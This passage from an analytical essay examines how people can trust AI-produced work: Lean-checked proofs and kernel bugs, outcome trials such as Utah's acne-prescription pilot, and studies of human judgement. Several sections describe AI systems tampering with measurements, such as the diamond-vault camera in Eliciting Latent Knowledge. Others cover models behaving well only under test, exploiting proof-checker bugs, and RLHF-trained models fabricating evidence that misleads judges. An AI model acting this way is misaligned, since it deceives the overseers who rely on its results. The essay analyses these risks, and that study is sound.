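The factor in brackets is zero whenever 2^s = 1, which happens at s = 0, at about 9.06i, and at infinitely many other points whose real part is 0. The release's statement excludes these points because it covers only zeros whose real part is greater than 0 and less than 1. It would be false if "greater than 0" were changed to "at least 0".

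Mistakes of this kind are usually noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. Another of the release's theorems is that L-functions have no zeros with a real part greater than ½. If someone replaced ½ with 1, the theorem would become a fact that mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century. Every checker would rightly accept a proof of it, and only a person who read the statement would notice the mistake.

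Even the right twenty lines depend on definitions elsewhere, such as Mathlib's definition of ζ. People have good reason to trust that definition, because Loeffler and Stoll used the same body of definitions to prove well-known theorems about primes. Trust is harder to justify for the formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups that the company Axiom announced in 2026. The theorem's original proof fills thousands of pages. Buzzard says that the theorem's statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

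He thinks the best evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is a good argument against accidental errors, because most of them would make such an intricate theorem false. The argument is weaker when an AI system influences the definitions and is rewarded for a successful proof, because it would also be rewarded for a definition that made the theorem too easy.

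### When the code and the words differ

People often attach Lean code to a written claim, but the code may not prove that claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of those cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did. *The Footprint Moved* reports a check of the Artificial Wasteland site by the people behind it. Six checkers accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, but 13 statements on its pages claimed more than the files proved.

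A written proof can also be wrong even when its Lean version is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned valid Lean code that used the correct factors. The code proved the theorem, but a user who took it as confirmation of the written proof would have been mistaken.

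Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five. They claim only that the Lean code can't show the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong.

Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The problem will return as people write explanations, because each one could contain mistakes that the Lean code doesn't.

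### Trusting the checkers

The kernel is a program, and it can have bugs. One came to light in July 2026 through the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, and the kernel accepted it.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Three days after Kumar's release, Kiran Gopinathan used the same bug to construct a short proof of a plain contradiction. Any statement follows logically from a contradiction, so the bug could make Lean accept a proof of anything. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

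A second checker, nanoda, should have caught the mistake, but a week-old version of it accepted the false proof too. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared such checkers to a spare car that the driver tows everywhere and that also fails to start when the first one breaks down.

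De Moura is more optimistic. The false proof needed a different bug in each program, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. After the incident, an OpenAI system found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This is fair evidence against Paulson's view, although these mistakes came from a deliberate search and not from a published proof. But checkers with a common design can share a bug. Lean4lean's developers had copied the official kernel's treatment of the same definitions, and their program had the same bug.

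AI makes such bugs more worrying. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models have become very good at finding them. He says some people feared that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof, but he has not seen a model try this unless someone asked it to. Lean's manual still advises treating unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious.

Breitner's answer was con-leche, the checker that took three minutes on the Riemann proof. It comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That proof translates everything in Lean into statements about sets. Whatever con-leche accepts is true under that translation, and a contradiction can't be true of sets, so con-leche can never accept one. This rules out bugs like the one in July and also addresses the worry that Lean's rules themselves might be faulty.

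Trusting such a proof still means assuming that set theory is free of contradictions, even with the extra axioms about very large infinite sets that the translation needs. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so mathematicians can't avoid an assumption like this. Most of modern mathematics already rests on set theory, though not always on the extra axioms.

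The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have a bug. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Breitner guarded against this by using AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. Both compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug.

The checking was also somewhat circular, and a sceptic could reasonably ask whether one AI system was checking its own work. Claude found the Riemann proof and, under Breitner's close supervision, wrote both con-leche and the proof that con-leche is sound, which Lean's official kernel then checked. Sutherland and Rubinstein also used Claude to run their tests. But people wrote Lean's original kernel and nanoda, and anyone with a large enough computer can download Sutherland's files and repeat the checks without Claude. The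 theorem could be false only if all these programs had accepted an invalid step. Maier quotes Sutherland's estimate that the chance of anything being "fishy" is "approximately zero", and it is hard to find a reason to disagree.

Proofs that people can read have a worse record. Three of OpenAI's 722 papers have already been withdrawn over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. On the day Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of it that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading Masullo's proof for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. People can be surer of the Riemann hypothesis than of many theorems whose proofs they understand, but they have not yet gained the new ideas that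 mathematicians usually want from a proof.

### A counterexample that people can check themselves

Some AI discoveries don't need any of this software. In July 2026 the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into a new list using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

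Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives Fable's map in full. It turns x, y and z into three new numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

If x and y are 0 and z is −1/4, the results are −1/4, 0 and 0. The results are the same when x is 1, y is −3/2 and z is 13/2. Both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy then equal −1/2, so the first result is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4, and the other two are 0. Since two different starting points give the same results, no map can undo this one. The remaining step is a short calculation to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere.

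A patient student can therefore be certain that the conjecture is false without trusting an AI company or a proof assistant, but still won't know why the map works. Terence Tao writes that it looks like "a massive miracle", because 1,329 coefficients in the determinant all have to cancel. Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation, but they didn't need it to accept the result.

A short check of this kind could settle the Riemann hypothesis only if the hypothesis were false, because a single nontrivial zero off the critical line would refute it. A proof has to cover infinitely many zeros, and nobody has found a short way to do that.

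### Software, advice and policy

Lean can also check software, because "this program always gives the right answer" is a mathematical statement if someone defines the right answer exactly. Con-leche is an example, and it is also fast. De Moura reports that it needs about 30% fewer computing steps than the official kernel to check all of Mathlib. AI systems that can write both a program and its proof could make such guarantees much more common.

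As with a theorem, somebody has to read the statement that a proof about a program establishes. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts customer records by date, with a proof that the output is always in date order. A program that deletes every record would pass, because an empty list is in order. The company must also require the output to contain the same records as the input. These two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody could list every condition for a hospital's whole computer system. Engineers can still prove the parts they can specify, such as a rule that no patient ever sees another patient's file.

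Most advice has no such statement to prove. If an AI system recommends one drug over another, a proof could establish that the recommendation follows from certain trial results and a certain way of weighing side effects, but not that this patient resembles the people in the trial or would weigh the side effects the same way. Proofs about pension reform have the same limit. Lean could confirm that a fund stays solvent if wages and birth rates stay within a given range, but not that they will stay there.

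## Can good results stand in for understanding?

Lean can't prove that a drug will help a patient, but doctors can give the drug to several thousand people and count how many get better. An outcome test like this judges an output by what happens when people use it, regardless of the reasoning behind it. If outcome tests were always good enough, people could safely rely on AI systems they didn't understand, much as drivers rely on a navigation app because it usually gets them there.

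### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine has long relied on results, as with lithium and aspirin. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

Explanations have often misled doctors. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed taking out more tissue would leave less cancer to come back. Trials later found that women who had smaller operations lived just as long. Other doctors gave breast cancer patients extremely high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, on the theory that a higher dose would kill more of the cancer. Trials found no such benefit. Researchers also expected beta-carotene and vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped one large trial early because people taking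 the supplements were getting lung cancer, and dying, more often than those taking a placebo.

A rule that doctors may use only treatments they can explain would have allowed all three of these, while a rule requiring a trial first would have stopped them much sooner. Aristotle noticed that people with experience but no theory often do better than people who know only the theory.

The same argument applies to diagnostic software. Suppose an opaque program finds 95 of every 100 cancers, and a program that doctors can follow finds 90. A hospital that insists on a program its doctors can follow will miss five more cancers in every hundred. The doctors' own judgement may be no easier to follow, since an experienced doctor often adjusts a dose for a patient's age and other illnesses without being able to say exactly how.

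Good results don't justify every use of an unexplained system. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, advises against opaque programs that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Reliability as a reason for trust

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. His example is an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is only luck, but if the machine is reliable, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, even if the owner doesn't know how the machine works.

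Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations, which take far too many steps for anyone to check. Under their "computational reliabilism", a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that most of its results are trustworthy. Goldman's theory requires only that the process is in fact reliable. Durán and Formanek add that the scientist must be able to give reasons for thinking so, and they describe four sources of such reasons:

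- **Verification and validation.** Verification, in their narrower sense of the word, means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation means comparing its results with measurements.
- **Robustness.** Scientists build several models with different structures and see whether they agree.
- **Past record.** They look at where the methods have succeeded and failed before.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own.

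Each of these sources must itself be reliable. A comparison with measurements, for example, is only as reliable as the instruments. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends, but people have the same difficulty with almost everything they believe.

Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to a broader range of algorithms. For current AI systems, though, some of the sources are weaker. Programmers can check that a climate simulation's code solves the equations physicists wrote down, but no such equations exist for a chatbot's medical advice. Several language models may agree because they learned the same mistake from the same web pages, and experts can't vouch for a model's reasoning when they can't follow it.

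That leaves measurements and the past record. AlphaFold 2, Beisbart's example of a system that people can trust without understanding it, does well on both. Every two years, biologists hold a competition in which programs predict the shapes of proteins before the measured shapes are public, so a program can't succeed by copying the answers.

An AI model's good record is evidence about its next result only if the model hasn't changed. When a company replaces the model behind a service, the service keeps a reputation based on the old model's results.

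Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity Durán and Formanek use, raises a different objection. A face-recognition program may be right almost every time and then identify an innocent person as a murderer. That one mistake hardly changes the error rate, but Humphreys thinks it is serious enough for people to stop calling the program reliable. A reliabilist can answer that people should demand a lower error rate where mistakes do more harm. This seems right, but someone then has to show that the error rate is that low.

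### Designs that a laboratory can sort

Some kinds of output are useful even when most attempts fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) describes laboratory tests of proteins designed by GPT-6.2, a general-purpose language model. The model designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to stick to one of five human proteins, including PD-L1, which some tumours use to hide from the immune system.

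凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that specialised programs then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava worked with OpenAI on the experiments. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, but its targets were partly different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

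A laboratory can find a protein design that binds without knowing why nine in ten fail. If each design has a 10.9% chance of binding, independently of the others, testing 27 gives a better than 95% chance of finding at least one that does. Each failure takes some time and money, but nobody is given a protein that didn't bind.

The model did better when it started from something that already worked. In a second experiment, it redesigned the binding parts of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions bound. It also redesigned fragments of five antibodies used as treatments, and 179 of 272 versions still bound.

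This kind of sorting works only if the test makes fewer mistakes than there are good designs to find. If a test wrongly reported binding for 1% of the designs that don't bind, about three of the 35 successes would be false. A laboratory could easily discover these by repeating the test. But if only one design in a thousand worked, the same test would produce about ten false successes for every true one.

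Passing the test also provides little evidence about properties it doesn't measure. A protein that sticks to almost everything will stick to its target too, but it would be a dangerous medicine. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that a protein that binds its target is still far from being a working drug. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

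### What a clean record can prove

A patient can't throw away a bad prescription as easily as a laboratory throws away a bad protein. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams without a doctor's visit. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the pilot covers only mild to moderate acne and that patients with worse cases go to a human doctor.

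ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of review by doctors. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. In the third, doctors review only a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the app passes to a doctor. To move to the next stage, the app must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

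How much would a record with no serious events prove? Suppose each patient has the same chance p of a serious event, and one patient's result doesn't affect another's. The chance that n patients all avoid one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call this the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

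| Patients with no serious event | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

A perfect record with 100 patients would be consistent with a serious event for one patient in 33, and a perfect record with 500 with one in 167. If a million people later used the app, that second rate would mean about 6,000 serious events. The true rate for acne creams is almost certainly far lower, but people know that from long experience with the creams, which Nolla calls "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence", not from the pilot.

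The bound also assumes that the patients resemble those who will use the app later. If the app misreads photographs of one skin type, and only 25 of the 500 patients have it, their failure rate could still be about 11% even if the test found no failures. Sunil's report counts 100 and 500 prescriptions, while ABC News counts patients. The difference matters because three prescriptions for one person with an unusual allergy aren't three independent trials.

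Agreement with doctors is a weaker test than it sounds. An app that agrees with doctors in 95 of the first 100 cases could still disagree with them about 10% of the time in the long run. The test also measures whether the app matches doctors' opinions, not whether patients' health improves. If the app were better than the doctors, the cases where it was right and they were wrong would lower its score.

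If each patient had a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, a pilot with 500 patients would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing even one, so a clean record would be almost no evidence against such a risk. Ruling out a higher rate would take three million patients with no catastrophe. Testing them in successive groups of 500 would take nearly 1,400 years if each group took 12 weeks, the minimum length of the pilot's first two stages. A widely used AI system might make a million decisions a day, and at the same one-in-a-million rate, the chance of a catastrophe on any given day would be about 63%.

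The law can make up for part of what a small pilot misses. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts for 12 months and says that the state doesn't endorse the technology. It forbids the company, Nolla, from using its terms of service to exclude liability for harm, and patients can still sue if the app physically harms them. Nolla therefore has reason to care about harms too rare to appear in the pilot, as long as patients can trace them to the app and the company can pay.

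### What users can find out for themselves

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge before buying, from experience goods, which she can judge only after using them. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which she cannot judge even after using them. Each group includes some AI outputs.

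| AI output | What the user can find out | Type of good |
|---|---|---|
| A seating plan that keeps certain guests apart | The host can check it against her list before the wedding | Search |
| A route through heavy traffic | The driver sees when she arrives | Experience |
| A protein meant to bind to a target | A laboratory can measure whether it binds | Experience |
| A daily pill to prevent heart attacks | A patient who stays well can't tell whether the pill was the reason | Credence |
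| A report that a program has no security holes | A year without a break-in doesn't settle it | Credence |
| A thirty-year pension reform | Officials see one result and can't see what would have happened otherwise | Credence |

One product can belong to more than one group. A patient who uses an acne cream can see whether her skin clears up, but not whether the cream was the cause. Sellers can profit from this uncertainty, as when a mechanic charges for replacing a part that still worked.

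A large trial can sometimes measure an effect that no single user could detect. Suppose a pill reduces the chance of a heart attack over ten years from 10% to 8%. No patient will know whether it helped her. But in a trial with 10,000 people in each group, researchers would expect about 1,000 heart attacks without the pill and 800 with it. If the pill did nothing, a difference of more than about 85 would occur less than one time in twenty, so a difference of 200 is strong evidence that it works.

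AI advice is harder to test this way when it concerns a single decision. A company can compare thousands of AI-written customer emails, but a country adopts one pension system at a time.

### Harm that comes late or can't be undone

From about 1940 to 1971, American doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol (DES) to prevent miscarriages. Most of the babies seemed healthy. In 1971 researchers linked the drug to a rare cancer in some of the daughters, who were by then in their teens and early twenties. A trial that followed the children only until age ten would have missed the cancer.

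Late results are even less useful for a technology that changes quickly. If an AI company replaces its model every few months, a five-year study of the model's advice will describe a system nobody uses any more.

Researchers often try to save time by measuring an early sign instead, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. But an early sign can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs reduced the irregular beats, but in a large trial, patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who took a placebo. To choose a good early sign, researchers need to know a good deal about how the harm happens.

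If a plan could do irreversible harm, testing it may cause that harm, as with the plans that worry Yudkowsky. People can sometimes avoid this by trying a plan on a small scale, and they can also count near misses.

Near misses are very valuable when people know something about how a disaster happens. Suppose doctors know that a certain disaster always begins with a wrong prescription, and that one wrong prescription in 10,000 ends in disaster. If the disaster followed one prescription in a million, 1% of prescriptions would be wrong, and a review of 500 would almost certainly find some. If the reviewers found none, they could put the rate of wrong prescriptions below 0.6%, and the chance of a disaster below one in a million. They would need three million cases to show this by counting only disasters. But they would have to recognise a wrong prescription when they saw one, and to be right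 about the figure of one in 10,000.

### When conditions change

In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was more accurate than the simpler models, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The hospital records did show this pattern. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and fewer of them died.

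If a hospital had used the network to decide who could safely go home, patients with asthma would have lost the intensive care that was keeping them alive. More testing on records from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received that care. A doctor who saw that the network treated asthma as a good sign could have caught the problem before anyone was harmed. Caruana and colleagues preferred a slightly less accurate model in which they could see the effect of asthma and correct it.

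One can fairly reply that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use its predictions to change that care. Regulators could therefore approve an AI system only for the exact uses in which it has passed a test, much as they approve drugs for particular illnesses. This rule is sensible and doesn't require anyone to understand the system, but somebody has to notice when a use has changed in a way that matters. That is easy if an acne app is used to diagnose cancer, but much harder if the app's patients slowly become older or start taking a new drug.

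### When there is nothing to compare

For about two thousand years, doctors bled their patients. Many recovered, and their doctors took this as evidence that bleeding worked. In the 1830s the French physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients who were bled early with those who were bled later. He found that bleeding did much less good than his colleagues believed.

Acne often improves by itself too. Suppose 60 of Nolla's first 100 patients have clearer skin after three months. If 40 of them would have improved with an inactive cream, the treatment helped 20 people, but if 60 would have improved anyway, it helped nobody on balance. The pilot's reported targets compare the app's decisions with doctors' decisions, which can't show how many patients the treatment helped. This gap matters less than it would for a new treatment because the creams have already been through trials.

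Many AI outputs have never been tried before. If a government follows an AI system's economic advice and the economy grows by 2%, nobody can see how much it would have grown without that advice. Successful warnings are similarly hard to verify. A company that shuts down its network because an AI system predicted an attack may never learn whether the attack was coming.

Researchers can randomly choose who uses an AI system, for example half of a group of hospitals, and compare their results with those of the rest. They can do this for routine work, but not when a decision affects everyone at once.

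### Measurements that a system can influence

An outcome test always uses a measurement of the outcome, not the outcome itself. This makes little difference if the system can't affect the measurement. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explore what might happen if it can.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system controls the vault's doors and machinery, and people watch the diamond through a camera. The developers train it to choose actions after which the camera still shows the diamond in place. One way to do this is to keep thieves out. Another is to let a thief take the diamond but put a picture of it in front of the camera. The camera image is the same in both cases, so a person who judges by the results will approve of both.

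More cameras would help against a clumsy system, but a more capable one might fool them all, and people who can't follow its plan wouldn't know where else to look. Training that rewards good images also rewards any method of producing them, including fooling the cameras.

The system might nonetheless have information about where the diamond is, because it has to predict what its own actions will do. Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask whether developers could train it to report that information. The developers could ask it questions that people can already answer, and reward correct answers. But two ways of answering would both earn a perfect score. The system could report its own information about the diamond, or it could report what a person watching the camera would believe. The answers differ only when the camera is misleading and people don't know it, so the developers have no such cases to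 train on. For each training method they considered, the researchers could describe a way it might fail.

Everyday measurements can go wrong in the same way. If a company rewards a medical chatbot for having few reported side effects, the chatbot might learn to give safer advice, or it might learn to reassure patients so well that they stop reporting their symptoms. Either change would reduce the number of reported side effects. A protein-design program has much less opportunity to distort its results this way, because it doesn't control the laboratory that measures binding.

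A system that recognises a test could also behave well only during the test, and its good results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves afterwards.

### Judging the process instead

People can also judge an output by how the system produced it. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argue for this in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022). They contrast systems trained only on final results with systems built from steps that people can understand and supervise.

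Stuhlmüller and Byun's example is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the reasons for each choice, not because they had launched thousands of telescopes and kept the design that worked. Stuhlmüller and Byun think AI could help in the same way with long-range forecasts, policy and theoretical research, where good outcome tests are scarce. They also think this approach would be safer, because a system that isn't rewarded for the final measurement has less to gain from tampering with it.

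Supervising steps has its own weaknesses. A reviewer who judges each step correctly 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of judging every step of a 100-step argument correctly. The steps a language model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. And if developers reward steps that reviewers approve of, that approval becomes another measurement the system can influence.

AI systems may soon do much of the work on making AI behave as people intend, which is called alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating the research itself and evaluating the process behind it. Evidence about the process can include how developers trained the AI system that did the research, how it behaves in other situations and what researchers can see of its internal workings. Such evidence could help people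 judge a paper even when nobody can follow its argument.

Carlsmith expects experimental research to be easier to evaluate than conceptual research, such as an argument about how a future system might behave. Other people can repeat an experiment, while philosophers often disagree about an argument for centuries. He hopes AI systems could first help with experiments, whose results would then give people better ways to decide whether to trust the systems with conceptual work.

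Judging results and judging the process fail in different places.

| Problem | Judging by results | Judging the process |
|---|---|---|
| A convincing explanation that is false | A trial can expose it | Reviewers may accept it |
| Harm that comes late | The evidence arrives after people have acted | Reviewers can foresee it if they know how the harm arises |
| Rare or irreversible disasters | The test is too small, or is itself the disaster | Reviewers can find the fault first if they can recognise it |
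| Changed conditions | Old results may not apply | Reviewers can see which conditions the reasoning depends on |
| Nothing to compare | Nobody can separate the effect from luck | Reviewers can judge the reasoning, but not measure the effect |
| Measurements the system can influence | Good figures may reward tampering | Reviewers can notice tampering if it shows in the steps |
| Tests the system can recognise | Good behaviour may end with the test | Evidence from inside the system may help, but its written steps may not |

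Results are still needed when people understand every step. The reasoning of the surgeons who removed too much tissue was easy to follow, but only a trial could show that it was wrong. People can run such a trial for an acne cream or a small protein. For a pension reform that no official can follow, the results will come too late and officials cannot check the steps, so they would have to rely on evidence about the AI system itself. Much of that evidence would come from how the system behaved on easier tasks, where it could have predicted that people would be able to catch its mistakes.

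## How well do people judge AI work beyond their own competence?

Most people who use an AI system have no trial results for the answer in front of them, so they read it and decide whether to accept it. Researchers study how well people do this by giving them answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong. This works only for questions that somebody can answer, so there is much less evidence about how people judge work that nobody can check.

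### Training models on people's approval

One early experiment was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. People rate a chatbot's answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers because they sound right, this training may teach the chatbot to sound right even when it is wrong.

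*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of this kind of reading had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests for it.

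The training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their work more often and accepted many more of their mistakes.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
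| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People put at least as much effort into checking the models' work after the training as before. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote. In the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Models trained on correctness instead of approval misled people far less.

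Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the model saw only the beginning of each passage, which in nearly nine cases out of ten didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it couldn't reward correct answers. When they supplied the whole passage, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from about 50% to more than 70%. They repeated only one of the three versions of the experiment, and did so without human judges.

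Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the reward flawed on purpose, because real raters often have no time to check a long source either. The critics also found that the programming model had seen only part of the problem in about a third of cases, but said they would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the programming result.

The criticism makes the reading task poor evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models. Still, the judges accepted about two in three of the trained models' wrong answers. The models were tiny by today's standards, so the experiment can't show how often current ones mislead people.

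### Following an AI that is wrong

Later researchers avoided this dispute by choosing the AI's mistakes themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. In three experiments with 1,372 people, they asked seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

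Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory.

| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many of these people would have thought of the tempting wrong answer themselves. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure.

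Relying on the chatbot helped on average, even though it was wrong about half the time. People who had it answered about 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% for those who didn't. If people had followed it just as readily however accurate it was, it would have helped on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Relying on it is a much worse policy when one mistake does more harm than several right answers can make up for.

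People also didn't seem to notice when the chatbot gave them wrong answers. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, and people who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people who can ask an AI still admit they don't know when that is the best answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, and an AI model that nearly always got them wrong.

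In the first two experiments, people without the AI said they didn't know 36% and 44% of the time. People who could ask the AI said they didn't know only 6% and 3% of the time. In the third experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

The researchers then gave people 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and gave nothing for "I don't know", so answering made sense only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. With a reminder before every question, people who had the AI asked it less often and said "I don't know" 8% of the time instead of 2%. But fewer than one in five of their answers were right, so they would have done better to say "I don't know" to nearly every question. People might be more careful if they could lose more than 10 cents.

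In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it now does in many search engines. Without money at stake, people said they didn't know in only 1% of cases.

Newer models often answered these film questions correctly, although three of them, including GPT-5.5, got the hardest one wrong. Both experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often current AI systems are wrong. They are mainly about people, and their results may hold for longer than results about a particular model. Better systems could even make people worse at noticing mistakes, because a user who gets one wrong answer in a thousand has little chance to practice.

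### Persuasion by the number of claims

Most political questions, unlike questions about films and prices, have no right answer, so people have to judge an argument and the facts offered for it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 UK adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to persuade them.

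Instructing the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructing it to appeal to people's moral values did worse than that plain instruction, and tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

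The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In an average conversation, a model made 5.6 checkable claims, and about one was inaccurate. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, it made 22, and six or seven were inaccurate.

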